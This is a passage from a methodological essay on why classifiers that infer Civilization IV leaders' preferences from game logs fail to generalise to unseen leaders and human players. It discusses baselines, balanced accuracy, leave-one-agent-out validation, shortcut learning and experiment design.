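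Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in real recordings from phones carried by 30 people during six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. The error rate was about 2% when they split the data by record, however many people they included. When they split it by person, the error rate fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with all 30. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports similarly inflated performance in another medical task.

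To study the cause, Saeb and colleagues simulated data in which each measurement is a sum of four parts:

measurement = a × (effect of the disease) + b × (the person's own peculiarity) + c × (variation between that person's records) + d × (general noise)

For Civilization IV, *a* would be how strongly a preference shows in the logs, and *b* how much leaders differ for other reasons. With few people, raising *b* barely affected the error rate under a record split, because the training data already contained nearly everyone's peculiarities, but greatly increased it under a split by person. The gap between the two splits was largest with few people and narrowed as the number grew from 4 to 32. Civilization IV, with six training leaders, is near the low end of that range.

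A match split, which tests the classifier on new matches by known players, is still the right test for some uses, such as inferring what a game's regular player wants on a given evening. But it can't support a claim about new players, even if the test is repeated. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeated cross-validation can give very stable scores that measure the wrong thing.

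### The 2010 classifier meets six new leaders

Spronck and den Teuling tested their classifier on Cyrus, Montezuma, Peter, Saladin, Victoria and Washington. Each leader played ten games, which gave 16,330 rows.

The test on known leaders used the same trained classifier and, again, ten new games per leader, so the two tests differed only in the leaders and in chance variation between games.

The class counts in Machado's thesis make it possible to compute the margin over the majority baseline, in percentage points:

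| Preference | Known leaders | Unseen leaders | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | +13.0 | −11.8 | 24.8 |
| Gold | +8.1 | −31.3 | 39.4 |
| Growth | +1.2 | −38.7 | 39.9 |
| Military | +25.7 | −32.0 | 57.7 |
| Religion | +14.3 | −24.2 | 38.5 |
| Science | +3.1 | −12.0 | 15.1 |

(The thesis gives one of the religion counts as 13,951, but the row only adds up if the figure is 13,591. That makes the baseline for unseen leaders 83.2%.)

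Every margin is positive for known leaders and negative for unseen ones. The table leaves out aggression, but Spronck and den Teuling report that it also fell below its baseline. They call the results "somewhat disappointing" and conclude that the model does not generalise well.

Raw accuracy alone would have hidden part of the failure. On culture, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 79% on rows from known leaders to 88% on rows from unseen leaders, but the baseline for unseen leaders was 100%.

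For science, the classifier was only 3.1 points above the baseline on known leaders. That left little room for a drop, so the small gap is not a success either.

The classifier has no access to the most common answer among the unseen leaders, so a fairer baseline would always give the most common answer from the training data. For culture, gold, religion and science, the baseline stays the same because the most common value is 0 in both groups. For growth, always answering "0" scores 30.5% on the unseen leaders, compared with the classifier's 30.8%. This changes the classifier's margin from −38.7 points to +0.3, so it did about as well as giving every leader the same answer, regardless of the game data.

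### Did Machado's classifiers generalise?

Machado trained Naive Bayes, AdaBoost and JRip on all the training data and tested them on the same six unseen leaders. None beat the majority baseline on any preference.

AdaBoost came closest, tying on three preferences. A program can tie this way by giving the same answer for every row, if that answer is the more common one. On growth, "no" was the less common answer, and AdaBoost scored 30.5%, exactly the score for always answering "no". Machado acknowledges that AdaBoost was giving the most frequent class.

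Yet the thesis claims in several places that the models generalise to new agents. The disagreement with the 2010 study arises largely because Machado measures improvement against the 2010 classifier, which scored between 12 and 39 points below the baseline on these six preferences. A model could therefore improve on it a lot without learning anything about preferences. On religion, for example, the 2010 classifier scored 59.0%, while a program that always answered "no" would score 83.2%, 24 points higher.

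Machado, Pappa and Chaimowicz (2012) make the same claim in the abstract of an earlier conference paper, *A binary classification approach for automatic preference modeling of virtual agents*. They describe their method, which used support vector machines, as "capable of generalizing to different agents". The abstract gives no accuracy for unseen agents, and the thesis reports no test of a support vector machine on them.

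The 2010 classifier was at least 11.8 points below the baseline on every preference in the table, so AdaBoost improved on it by at least that much on the three preferences where it tied the baseline. A program that stops giving confident wrong answers about new players is also less likely to annoy them. These are reasons to prefer a constant answer to a bad classifier, but they don't show that AdaBoost found a sign of those preferences that carries over to new leaders.

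Part of the gain may also come from an easier task, since with Machado's two labels, confusing a military value of 2 with a 5 does not count as an error.

Machado's results are also harder to use for measuring the generalisation gap. For military and religion, the 100% scores on known leaders depended on the two after-game features, which the tests on unseen leaders left out, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the new agents alone. The amount of training data also changed, because the tests on known leaders used a 25% sample.

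### When the common answer changes

The two groups of leaders also differ in how often each preference occurs:

| Preference | Known leaders who have it | Unseen leaders who have it | Total of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Hatshepsut, Louis XIV | none | 2 |
| Gold | Mansa Musa, Napoleon | Montezuma, Victoria | 4 |
| Growth | Alexander | Cyrus, Peter, Victoria, Washington | 5 |
| Military | Alexander, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Tokugawa | Cyrus, Montezuma, Saladin, Washington | 8 |
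| Religion | Hatshepsut, Mansa Musa | Saladin | 3 |
| Science | Tokugawa | Peter | 2 |

A preference's base rate is the share of rows in which it is present. For growth, the base rate is about 18% among known leaders and 69.5% among unseen ones. A shift this large can turn a positive margin into a negative one even if the classifier recognises the preference equally well in both groups.

To see how, let *p* be the base rate. The hit rate is the share of "present" rows that the classifier labels "present", and the rejection rate is the share of "absent" rows that it labels "absent". Then:

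accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × rejection rate

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a hit rate of 50% and a rejection rate of 95%. It is biased against answering "present", as one would expect if growth was rare in its training data. With known leaders, its accuracy is 0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 95 = 86.9%, nearly five points above the baseline of 82%. With unseen leaders, the same hit and rejection rates give an accuracy of 0.695 × 50 + 0.305 × 95 = 63.7%, almost six points below the baseline of 69.5%.

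Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the hit rate and the rejection rate. The invented classifier gets 72.5% in both groups, while any program that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

A score below the majority baseline therefore does not by itself prove that a classifier learned nothing useful. For growth, however, the 2010 classifier's accuracy of 30.8% is low enough to show that its balanced accuracy was no better than about 50%, the level expected by chance. If it had labelled every "absent" row correctly, those rows alone would have given it 30.5%, so it could have labelled less than half a percent of the "present" rows correctly. Any other combination of the two rates that gives 30.8% has a lower average.

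For religion, the published accuracy of 59.0% is much less informative. The balanced accuracy could be 75% if the classifier recognised all of Saladin's rows and raised many false alarms about the other leaders, which would be evidence that something carried over to a new leader. It could also be 35%, which is worse than guessing, if the classifier missed all of Saladin's rows. Other below-baseline scores, including Machado's, are ambiguous in the same way unless the hit rate is also reported.

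None of the unseen leaders favours culture, so the test has no hit rate for that preference and cannot show whether the classifier would recognise it in a new leader. The test could only detect false alarms, which occurred in 11.8% of the rows.

### Designing a better test

The cleanest comparison would test two classifiers on the same rows, such as Hatshepsut's games in the known test set. One classifier would train on data that include her other games, and the other on data that include none of her games. The base rate is the same for both, so it can't explain a difference between their scores. Repeating this for every leader would give a generalisation gap for each one.

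*Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (2026) follows part of this plan. It studies programs that estimate the force between a person's body and the ground, and uses the same configuration for a split by trial and a split by person, so that the two differ only in what is held out. In Civilization IV, that would mean using the same features, labels, learning method and amount of training data for both splits.

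When all the games are duels, Alexander's play also affects his opponents' logs, which contain features such as the difference between the two players' culture. A strict test on Alexander as an unseen leader therefore has to remove both logs of every game he played from the training data. With the 2010 data, this removes 40 of the 120 games. The classifier trained with Alexander included should also train on only 80 games, or the extra data will give it an advantage.

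This procedure is usually called leave-one-subject-out, or here leave-one-agent-out. Each leader in turn is the test set, and the classifier trains on all the others. With the original six leaders, the procedure cannot work for growth or science. Alexander, for example, is the only one who favours growth, so when he is held out the classifier has no example of that preference to learn from. Using all twelve leaders would give at least two examples of every preference.

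#### Scoring one leader at a time

*Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions* (2025) notes that, with this procedure, all the samples in a test split may belong to one class. This always happens in Civilization IV, because a leader's preferences never change. For example, Hatshepsut's games can show how often the classifier detects a preference for culture when it is present, but not how often it correctly rejects one when it is absent.

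Balanced accuracy therefore has to be calculated across leaders. For culture, the researcher would average the hit rates of Hatshepsut and Louis XIV, average the rejection rates of the other ten, and then average the two results. This also gives each leader equal weight within their group, regardless of how long their games were. Half of the culture score would depend on two leaders, which shows how thin the evidence is.

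Leaving out one leader at a time introduces a bias. With twelve leaders, two of whom favour culture, removing Hatshepsut leaves one culture leader among eleven (9%), while removing Cyrus leaves two (18%). The training data therefore contits fewest examples of a culture preference when the left-out leader has one. Many classifiers tend to predict the more common answer, so this lowers their scores.

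*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured the effect on random data, where no method can do better than chance. The measure was auROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the cases and 0.5 for a random one. Logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, should have averaged 0.5 but averaged 0.23.

The proposed remedy is to remove one more training example, chosen at random from the class opposite to that of the test case, so that every training set has the same class balance. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median score from 0.74 to 0.81. With so few leaders, losing another example is a serious drawback. When Cyrus is the test case, the remedy removes either Hatshepsut or Louis XIV, which leaves only one leader with a culture preference to learn from.

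Another possibility is to hold out leaders in pairs, one with the preference and one without. For culture there are 2 × 10 = 20 such pairs, and each leaves ten leaders in training, one of whom has the culture preference. The classifier passes if it finds more evidence of the preference in the leader who has it, which a guess would get right half the time. Every training set has the same balance, and no leader has to be discarded. Holding out pairs also answers, at least partly, an objection from Varoquaux in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. He advises against leaving out single cases because very small test sets measure error poorly, and recommends holding out 10% to 20% of the data, a range that includes two leaders out of twelve (17%).

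#### Counting leaders instead of rows

The unseen test set has 16,330 rows, but they describe only six leaders. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much independent evidence such data contain:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *N* is the number of rows, *m* the average number of rows per leader, and *ρ* the correlation between rows from the same leader. In the unseen set, *m* is about 2,722. The table shows what this would mean for an accuracy of 60%, with correlations chosen for illustration:

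| Correlation between a leader's rows | Effective number of rows | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,330 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 60 | ±12 points |
| 0.6 | 10 | ±30 points |

If cases from the same leader had a correlation of 1, there would be only six independent cases, one per leader. Even a weak correlation makes small differences in accuracy between classifiers meaningless as evidence about new leaders. The same limit applies to failures. The 2010 results clearly show that the classifier failed on these six leaders, but we can't use them to estimate precisely how it would do on six others.

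The simplest safeguard is to publish a result for every leader. Suppose a leader counts as correctly labelled if the classifier is right about more than half of their rows, and an uninformative classifier has a 50% chance of labelling each leader correctly. It would get at least five of six leaders right about 11% of the time. With twelve leaders, it would get at least ten right about 2% of the time, so ten correct labels would be fairly good evidence. For culture, though, always answering "no" also gets ten of twelve right, so the researcher has to report the hits separately.

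#### What a better split cannot repair

Little objects that splitting by person can remove part of the pattern from the training data, when only the held-out person supplied it, and no classifier can then be expected to find it. He suspects that this explains some of the losses Saeb and colleagues observed. In Civilization IV, the objection applies most strongly to science. With twelve leaders, a classifier tested on Peter can learn a preference for science only from Tokugawa, whose isolationism holds back his research. A failure would not show that an interest in science is unrecognisable in general, but it would correctly show how a classifier trained on these leaders does with a new one, which is the practical question.

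Little also objects that splitting the data by person does not remove a misleading association that many people share. If all the healthy people in a medical study are younger than the patients, a program can detect age instead of disease and still score well on people it has never seen.

Among the original six leaders, only Hatshepsut and Louis XIV favour culture, and they are also the only two with an aggression value of 3. A classifier that had learned to recognise moderate aggression could therefore label Hatshepsut correctly after training on Louis XIV, and this would count as success on culture in leave-one-agent-out testing. The association does not hold among the unseen leaders, because Saladin, Victoria and Washington have an aggression value of 3 but no interest in culture. A classifier that relied entirely on moderate aggression would wrongly predict a preference for culture in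 about half the unseen rows. The 2010 classifier did so in 11.8%, so it must have used something else as well.

Choosing leaders with different combinations of preferences is therefore as important as choosing more leaders. Little advises running both kinds of split and comparing the results. A large difference suggests that the classifier is relying on the subject's identity, and the researcher then has to find out which features reveal that identity.

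## Why the classifier learned leaders instead of preferences

A leader's preferences never change, so a program that can tell who is playing can get all seven values right without having learned anything about preferences in general. The table below gives the values that Spronck and den Teuling published for the twelve leaders. Each leader has one flavour at 5, one at 2 and the other four at 0:

| Leader | Group | Flavour at 5 | Flavour at 2 | Aggression |
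|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | known | military | growth | 5 |
| Hatshepsut | known | culture | religion | 3 |
| Louis XIV | known | culture | military | 3 |
| Mansa Musa | known | gold | religion | 1 |
| Napoleon | known | military | gold | 4 |
| Tokugawa | known | science | military | 4 |
| Cyrus | unseen | military | growth | 4 |
| Montezuma | unseen | military | gold | 5 |
| Peter | unseen | science | growth | 4 |
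| Saladin | unseen | military | religion | 3 |
| Victoria | unseen | gold | growth | 3 |
| Washington | unseen | military | growth | 3 |

Among the known leaders, only Alexander has a growth value above zero. A growth classifier that recognised Alexander and predicted 0 for everyone else would therefore score 100% on known leaders. A science classifier could do the same by recognising Tokugawa.

The classifier does not even need to recognise Alexander, since he is also the only known leader with an aggression value of 5. The rule that very aggressive leaders are interested in growth works for all of the first six leaders. Among the other six, it is right only about Saladin. It misses the interest in growth of Cyrus, Peter, Victoria and Washington, and wrongly predicts one for Montezuma.

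### Six examples per preference

The training set has almost 55,000 rows, but each label belongs to a leader, so there are only six independent examples for any one preference. Alexander's 9,000 or so rows describe his play in great detail, but they can't show which parts of it go with his growth value and which are particular to him.

With so few examples, coincidences are common. If a trait is unrelated to the preference and equally likely to be high or low in each leader, the chance that it matches the preference in all *n* leaders, or is the opposite in all of them, is 2/2ⁿ. That is 1 in 32 for six leaders and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. Forty unrelated traits would produce, on average, 1.25 such coincidences for each preference with six leaders, but about 0.02 with twelve.

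Forty is a reasonable number. Civilization Modding Wiki's *Civ4LeaderHeadInfos*, a guide for people who edit the game, lists over 50 single-number settings for each leader in addition to the flavours. Some are the same for every leader, but many differ. They affect how readily a leader builds wonders, trades technology, makes peace or burns captured cities.

One of these numbers affects how likely a leader is to start a limited war, with lower values making war more likely. A player called beckdawg, in *AI personalities and how they like to wage war*, a forum post, listed it for 36 leaders. Next to the military values, it looks like this:

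| Known leader | Military | Limited-war number | Unseen leader | Military | Limited-war number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 5 | 40 | Montezuma | 5 | 40 |
| Napoleon | 5 | 40 | Saladin | 5 | 100 |
| Louis XIV | 2 | 60 | Cyrus | 5 | 160 |
| Tokugawa | 2 | 60 | Washington | 5 | 160 |
| Hatshepsut | 0 | 200 | Peter | 0 | 60 |
| Mansa Musa | 0 | 200 | Victoria | 0 | 160 |

For the known leaders, either column determines the other, so a classifier that had learned to detect how readily a leader starts small wars would get every military value right, including the difference between a 2 and a 5. This pattern does not hold for the unseen leaders. If the classifier gave each of them the military value of the known leaders with the nearest limited-war number, it would be right about Montezuma and Victoria and wrong about the other four.

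The 2010 classifier was right on about a third of the military rows from unseen leaders, as this explanation would predict, but that may be a coincidence. The classifier never saw the limited-war number, only its possible effects, such as declarations of war. The list also includes leaders from later expansions of the game, so some values may differ from those in the version that Spronck and den Teuling used. The wiki and the forum post disagree about one of Bismarck's numbers. Still, this explanation of why military had the largest generalisation gap of the six preferences is plausible.

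### Military and religion

In the training data, a preference for the military is impossible to tell apart from the lack of a preference for religion. Hatshepsut and Mansa Musa are the only known leaders with an interest in religion and the only ones with no interest in the military, so the other four all prefer the military and do not prefer religion. The class counts in Machado's thesis confirm this. In the known test set, 6,337 rows have no military preference, and the same 6,337 rows have a religion preference.

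With Machado's two labels, the algorithm gets the same problem twice with the answers swapped. If it treats the two labels alike, it will produce the same classifier both times, so every row it labels "military" will also get the label "no religion".

The link fails for three of the unseen leaders, since Saladin has both preferences and Peter and Victoria have neither. A model that judged the military preference perfectly in the unseen leaders, but inferred religion from the link it had learned, would be right about religion only for Cyrus, Montezuma and Washington, an accuracy of 49.8%. Neither study reports this figure, but it follows from the class counts.

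Such a model must get one of the two preferences right and the other wrong on every row from Saladin, Peter or Victoria. It can get both right on rows from the other three unseen leaders, so its two accuracies can add up to at most 149.8%. The two majority baselines for the unseen leaders also add up to 149.8%, because answering "military, no religion" for everyone gets both preferences right for Cyrus, Montezuma and Washington, and one right for each of the rest. With Machado's labels, then, no classifier trained on the six training leaders could have beaten the baseline on both preferences, however good its features were.

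Spronck and den Teuling's labels distinguish a military value of 2 from a value of 5, so their two classifiers did not have to be exact mirror images. The boundary between 0 and all other values is still in the same place.

### Identical values, different play

Alexander, Cyrus and Washington have the same six flavour values: 5 for military, 2 for growth and 0 for the rest. If these values determined behaviour, the three leaders should play alike.

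Leaders with the same military value don't all behave alike, and the game files give some idea why. According to the Civilization Modding Wiki, flavours make a leader prefer certain things when choosing, for example, technologies and buildings. Separate numbers affect when the leader goes to war. The one for total war runs from 50 (very likely) to 400 (unlikely), and beckdawg gives 50 for Alexander and 200 for both Cyrus and Washington. For limited war, Alexander has 40 and the other two have 160. Alexander will also consider a total war against a rival with whom he shares no border, while Cyrus and Washington need a good deal of adjacent land first. A military value of 5 may therefore lead all three to build barracks, but only Alexander is likely to use the troops soon.

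Army size is also an unreliable sign of the preference. Alexander and Napoleon both have a military value of 5, but *Let's fix the weak leaders*, another forum post, reports that Napoleon has a 40% chance of building a unit, the highest of any leader. According to the wiki, Napoleon also gets a fixed bonus of 6 when he estimates his chances in battle, which makes him more willing to attack. Most leaders get no such bonus. Both differences can show up in the logs, although neither is part of his military value.

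Some of these numbers also cast doubt on earlier comparisons. Machado and colleagues compared Mansa Musa with Louis XIV to see whether a preference for gold shows in the treasury. According to the wiki, the amount of a leader's gold that is available for trade is set by a number that is the same for every leader except those two. This could affect their treasuries separately from any preference for gold, so they were an unlucky pair to compare.

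### Whom the program mistook for whom

Spronck and den Teuling first suspected that their model had overfitted, meaning it had learned details specific to the six training leaders. They reasoned that, if so, the same algorithm should be able to identify the leader. They trained a new classifier to do that and looked at its mistakes.

The classifier recognised Alexander and Mansa Musa well among the known leaders. It often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, took Napoleon for Alexander, and took Tokugawa for either Alexander or Napoleon. The mistakes mostly stayed within a play style, since Hatshepsut and Louis XIV are mildly aggressive and cultural, and Alexander and Napoleon are highly aggressive and military. Spronck and den Teuling therefore concluded that the approach was particularly good at recognising play styles.

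This is a fair reading, but Hatshepsut and Louis XIV are the only leaders with a "cultural style" in these data. Even if a program has learned what those two have in common, we don't know whether a third leader with a cultural style would share it.

The leader classifier's mistakes also fit the preference results. Growth and science were the two preferences on which the 2010 model barely beat the baseline. A program that infers preferences by recognising leaders will wrongly assign a growth preference to Napoleon or Tokugawa whenever it mistakes them for Alexander, which cancels some of the benefit of recognising the real Alexander. If it often fails to recognise Tokugawa, the only leader with a science preference, it will often miss that preference. This evidence is indirect because the leader classifier and the preference classifiers are separate programs, but they learned from the same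 rows with the same algorithm.

The researchers then ran the leader classifier on the unseen leaders. It could only assign them the names of the six leaders it was trained on, and most were hard to label. But it confidently labelled Washington as Mansa Musa, who has no military preference. Cyrus, Peter and Saladin showed similarities with Napoleon.

Here is what would happen if each of these four simply received the values of his look-alike:

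| Unseen leader | Look-alike | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Mansa Musa | culture, science | aggression, gold, growth, military, religion |
| Cyrus | Napoleon | aggression, culture, military, religion, science | gold, growth |
| Peter | Napoleon | aggression, culture, religion | gold, growth, military, science |
| Saladin | Napoleon | culture, growth, military, science | aggression, gold, religion |

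If the classifier treated Washington like Mansa Musa and the other three leaders like Napoleon, it would predict culture correctly for all four but gold for none of them. The gold errors are consistent with the actual test. Four of the six unseen leaders have a gold value of 0, yet the classifier was right about gold on fewer than half the rows, so it must have predicted an interest in gold for some leaders who had none.

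Spronck and den Teuling say that Washington resembles Mansa Musa because both have a "peaceful, economically driven play style", and that special-purpose code mostly determines the leaders' play styles. They think the model failed because the new leaders' styles did not match those in the training set. Both known leaders with a military value of 5 are highly aggressive, but some unseen leaders with that value are highly aggressive and others have low aggression.

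The table of values supports the last point: the four unseen leaders with a military value of 5 have aggression values of 3, 3, 4 and 5. But it fits another part of the explanation less well. The paper calls Cyrus, Peter and Saladin "the three aggressive leaders" of the unseen group, yet Saladin's aggression value is 3, the same as Victoria's and Washington's, and the highest in the group is Montezuma's 5. So aggression values alone don't explain which leaders resembled Napoleon, and neither do the war numbers, which are much the same for Cyrus and Washington. The remaining possible explanations are the special-purpose code, the other numbers in the files, and the traits that give each civilisation its own advantages. Nobody has tested which of these is responsible.

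A leader's gold value does not reliably predict economic play either. The paper finds no "clearly economical leaders" in the unseen group, although Victoria has a gold value of 5, the same as Mansa Musa. Washington, whom it describes as economically driven, has a gold value of 0.

### JRip's rule about 20 turns of war

Some of the rules that JRip produced in Machado's thesis look nothing like descriptions of a preference. One requires exactly 20 turns of war.

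A leader who cares about culture might well fight less than others, so a rule such as "fewer than 20 turns of war" would make some sense. It is hard to see why exactly 20 turns should indicate an interest in culture when 19 and 21 do not. The rule about exactly 20 turns more likely describes particular matches. If the feature counts all the turns of war so far, a leader who makes peace after 20 turns and never fights again will have a count of 20 on every later turn, so one long match can supply hundreds of identical values.

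The thesis reports that the rule classified 722 culture cases correctly. Without its first 100 turns, a match gives at most 360 rows per player, so these 722 rows must come from at least three matches, and three would be enough. None of the unseen leaders favours culture, so none of the rows can come from them, and the figure is no evidence that the rule works on new leaders.

JRip's check on held-out rows may not catch such a rule. If the program chooses those rows at random, many will come from the same three matches, where the condition about 20 turns helps a great deal. Holding out whole matches would probably have removed that condition, and holding out whole leaders would have been even safer.

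Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning. A program learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training data, but for an unintended reason. In the standard example, a program trained to recognise cows from photographs taken in fields learns to look for grass, so it misses a cow on a beach. More photographs of cows in fields would only strengthen its reliance on grass, just as more games between the same six leaders would strengthen the classifier's reliance on recognising leaders. Saeb and colleagues' example, the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease from walking speed, went wrong in the same way.

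### Changing the training data

The obvious remedy is to train on more leaders. Adding the six unseen ones would break several of the false links, because Saladin, Peter and Victoria are exceptions to the rule about military and religion, and Montezuma is very aggressive without favouring growth. There are 36 leaders in beckdawg's list, so more could be added.

Training on more leaders removes coincidental links between traits, but it may not remove links the game's designers made on purpose. A designer who wants a warlike character will probably raise his military value and also make him quick to declare war. If that is true of most leaders, a classifier can rely on declarations of war, score well on average, and still be wrong about a leader like Washington. The earlier arithmetic doesn't cover this case because it assumes the traits are unrelated.

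Spronck and den Teuling suggest training on leaders with extreme values. They noticed that preferences were easier to predict when the training set included high values for them, and a leader with a single 10 should show that preference more clearly than one with a 2. But the evidence is mixed. The highest religion value in the training set is 2, and the model beat the baseline comfortably on religion. The highest science value is 5, and the model barely beat the baseline on science. The link between religion and military may explain the first result, and Tokugawa's isolationism may explain the second.

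Extreme leaders also have their own quirks. The wiki's example file, for Bismarck, gives him a 10 for military and no other flavour. Yet his number for total war is 200, the same as Hatshepsut's, and his number for limited war is 120, three times Alexander's. A classifier that learned the military preference from Bismarck could associate it with being well armed but rarely attacking. A training set with one extreme leader for each flavour would also tie every preference to a single leader, which is already the problem with growth and science.

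Their second suggestion is to predict play style instead of preference values, which is sensible if the purpose is to adapt a game to its player. A game would probably respond better to Washington by treating him as a peaceful trader than by using his military value of 5. But no file records a leader's play style, so there would be no reliable answer to check the predictions against. The researchers' description of Saladin as one of the three aggressive leaders shows the risk, because they gave it after seeing which leaders the classifier had grouped together. Experienced players would have to label the styles before seeing the classifier's output. Even then, the new classifier would describe how a leader plays without showing what he is disposed to pursue.

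They also propose trying a simpler game with less varied play. That would make success more likely, but it would not show whether the method works in a game as complicated as this one.

The way to fix the cause is to vary the preferences independently of the leader. The flavours are entries in an editable text file, so a researcher could give Alexander a 5 for culture and a 0 for military while keeping everything else about him, including his special-purpose code and his war numbers. Six leaders with each of the 36 possible profiles make 216 combinations. The original training set has 240 logs, so an experiment of about the same size could cover every combination once, and knowing that the player is Alexander would then not help in guessing his preferences.

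A small link between military and religion would remain, because each of the game's profiles can have at most two flavours above zero. Of the 11 profiles that include military, 2 also include religion (18%), compared with 9 of the 25 that don't include military (36%). If the game accepts other combinations, the researcher can remove this link too by setting each flavour at random.

The edited leaders would also make testing easier. A held-out Saladin who plays some games with a religion value of 0 and others with a value of 5 gives both a hit rate and a rejection rate, which no unedited leader can. Any difference between the two sets of games is due to the religion value or to chance.

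Such an experiment could also decide between two explanations that the existing data can't separate. The training leaders may have tied preferences to identities, or, as Spronck and den Teuling mention in their conclusion, the features may not be sufficient to derive precise values. If Alexander's logs look the same with a growth value of 0 as with a 2, no choice of training leaders will help, and the classifier needs different features. If the logs differ and the difference is similar in other leaders, the preference can be inferred from them, and the 2010 training set was the main obstacle. Neither Civilization IV study varied the values in this way.

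## From computer players to people

Spronck and den Teuling trained their classifier only on the six computer leaders, then also tried it on two people. A novice played two games, against Julius Caesar and Mansa Musa. A veteran played four, against Louis XIV, Tokugawa, Napoleon and Mansa Musa. Both players wrote comments describing their focus and noting the turn whenever they changed it. The researchers translated the comments into preference values.

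For the novice, the classifier scored below the majority baseline on every preference. For the veteran, it scored 92% on culture (baseline 51%) and 81% on gold (baseline 56%), and roughly matched the baseline on growth, military and religion. The researchers give no figures for aggression or science.

The researchers were somewhat surprised that the classifier did better on the veteran than on the unseen leaders. But they had asked the veteran to keep to one focus for the whole game, as a computer leader does. The veteran and the novice therefore differed in their instructions as well as their experience, and we can't tell from the test which difference mattered. Game length may also have affected the results. If each game supplied one log, the novice's games lasted about 430 turns on average and the veteran's about 230.

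The culture result is the most interesting because its baseline is 51%, which means that about half the veteran's rows had a culture preference. The veteran kept to one focus per game, so the preference must have been present in some games and absent in others. The classifier could not have told these games apart by recognising the player, who was the same person in all of them. This makes the test a small version of the experiment in which a researcher edits a leader's preferences and changes nothing else.

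Still, the 509 rows come from only four games. The classifier was wrong on about 40 rows, so it probably got most of the rows in each game right, but guessing once per game at random would get all four games right one time in 16. The veteran also faced a different opponent in each game, and many features compare the two players, so some of the differences between games may have come from the opponents.

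Spronck and den Teuling add that when the classifier was wrong about a preference with more than two values, 60–80% of its errors were near misses, such as a 2 instead of a 5. Random errors would include a similar share of near misses. The Gold preference, for example, can be 0, 2 or 5. If the correct value is 2, every error is a near miss, and if it is 0 or 5, half of random errors would be. If the three values were equally common, 67% of random errors would be near misses.

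### Seven volunteers

In *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina*, Machado (2013) tested more people. Seven volunteers each played one duel with a logging program installed. A game could take more than four hours, so few people agreed to take part. Afterwards, the volunteers ticked which of six preferences they thought they had acted on, and rated their confidence in this answer from 0 to 5.

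The classifiers had again learned only from the six original leaders. Here is how often they agreed with the volunteers' answers, over 1,825 rows:

| Preference | JRip | AdaBoost | Naive Bayes | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 94.5% | 91.5% | 12.8% | 94.5% |
| Gold | 74.5% | 74.5% | 35.9% | 80.3% |
| Growth | 36.3% | 35.5% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Military | 25.7% | 21.3% | 61.7% | 78.7% |
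| Religion | 54.5% | 60.7% | 25.3% | 53.5% |
| Science | 1.6% | 1.6% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

No classifier did well across all six preferences. Machado points out that at least one scored above 50% for each preference, and suggests that combining them might work better. But AdaBoost gave the same answer for nearly every row, and Naive Bayes usually gave the opposite one. For growth, AdaBoost answered "no" and Naive Bayes mostly answered "yes". If one classifier always predicts "yes" and another always predicts "no", one of them will be right at least half the time, whatever the players prefer.

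Religion is the only preference on which any classifier appears to beat the baseline, and the baseline itself is probably wrong. In the training data, agents are interested in religion exactly when they are not interested in the military, so Naive Bayes always predicts one interest or the other, never both. One experienced volunteer reported no interest in the military, which Naive Bayes predicted correctly on 95.4% of rows. It must therefore have predicted an interest in religion on those same rows. But its score for religion on this volunteer was 4.6%, so the volunteer can't have reported such an interest. The baseline of 53.5% can only be obtained by counting the volunteer as interested in religion. The corrected baseline is 60.7%, which is exactly AdaBoost's score because AdaBoost predicted no interest in religion for everyone.

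The classifiers' balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from the results for individual volunteers in an appendix to the thesis, confirms how little they had learned about people. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this measure. Across three classifiers and six preferences, the best of the 18 scores is about 54%, for Naive Bayes on gold, and even that depends on the only volunteer who reported an interest in gold.

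Seven players are too few to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. Machado considers them enough, citing a rule that usability tests need only three to five users, but that rule is about finding faults in an interface. A few users can reveal a fault because one that stops one user may well stop others. Only one of the seven players reported an interest in culture, and the only one who reported no interest in science supplied just 29 rows.

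#### Does experience help?

Machado also compared three experienced players, who were confident in their answers, with four beginners. JRip did better with the experienced players on gold, growth and religion, and worse on the other three preferences. Naive Bayes scored much higher with the experienced players than with the beginners on the military preference (96.2% against 39.3%), but much lower on gold (8.5% against 53.7%).

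These swings are mostly due to the players' answers. None of the experienced players reported an interest in the military or gold. Naive Bayes tended to predict "no" for military and "yes" for gold, so it did well on military and badly on gold.

Machado concludes that the results contradict den Teuling's suggestion that experienced players are easier to classify. The results do show that experience alone gave no consistent advantage, but nobody asked these volunteers to keep to one focus, so the 2010 finding about focused play could still be right.

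### What a player's own label records

When a classifier disagrees with a volunteer, the volunteer's answer may be wrong. Machado gives several reasons. Players may find it hard to separate the preferences they showed from the ones they would like to have. They may also judge themselves by a different standard from the one the game's designers used. Even someone who examines the game by hand can find it hard to decide whether a player has a preference.

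The answers about science illustrate the problem with standards. Six of the seven volunteers said they had acted on a preference for science, whereas only two of the twelve leaders in the earlier tests have one. Every player has to do research to keep up in Civilization IV, so a volunteer who remembers spending most of the game on research may tick "science" even if most other players do just as much. A leader's number describes a bias on top of what every player does.

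The volunteers could also tick as many preferences as they liked. Their individual results imply that three of them ticked three or four, but no leader has more than two flavours above zero. The classifiers were therefore never trained on a player with the combination of interests that these three reported.

Preferences can also change during a game. Suppose a volunteer spends 200 turns building theatres, is invaded, and fights for the next 100. If she ticks both culture and military, both labels apply to all 300 turns, and a classifier that correctly detects the change is penalised. The 2010 study partly avoided this by asking players to note when they changed focus. But its researchers had to turn written comments into numbers, and a comment like "I wanted some more gold" doesn't determine whether the value should be 2 or 5.

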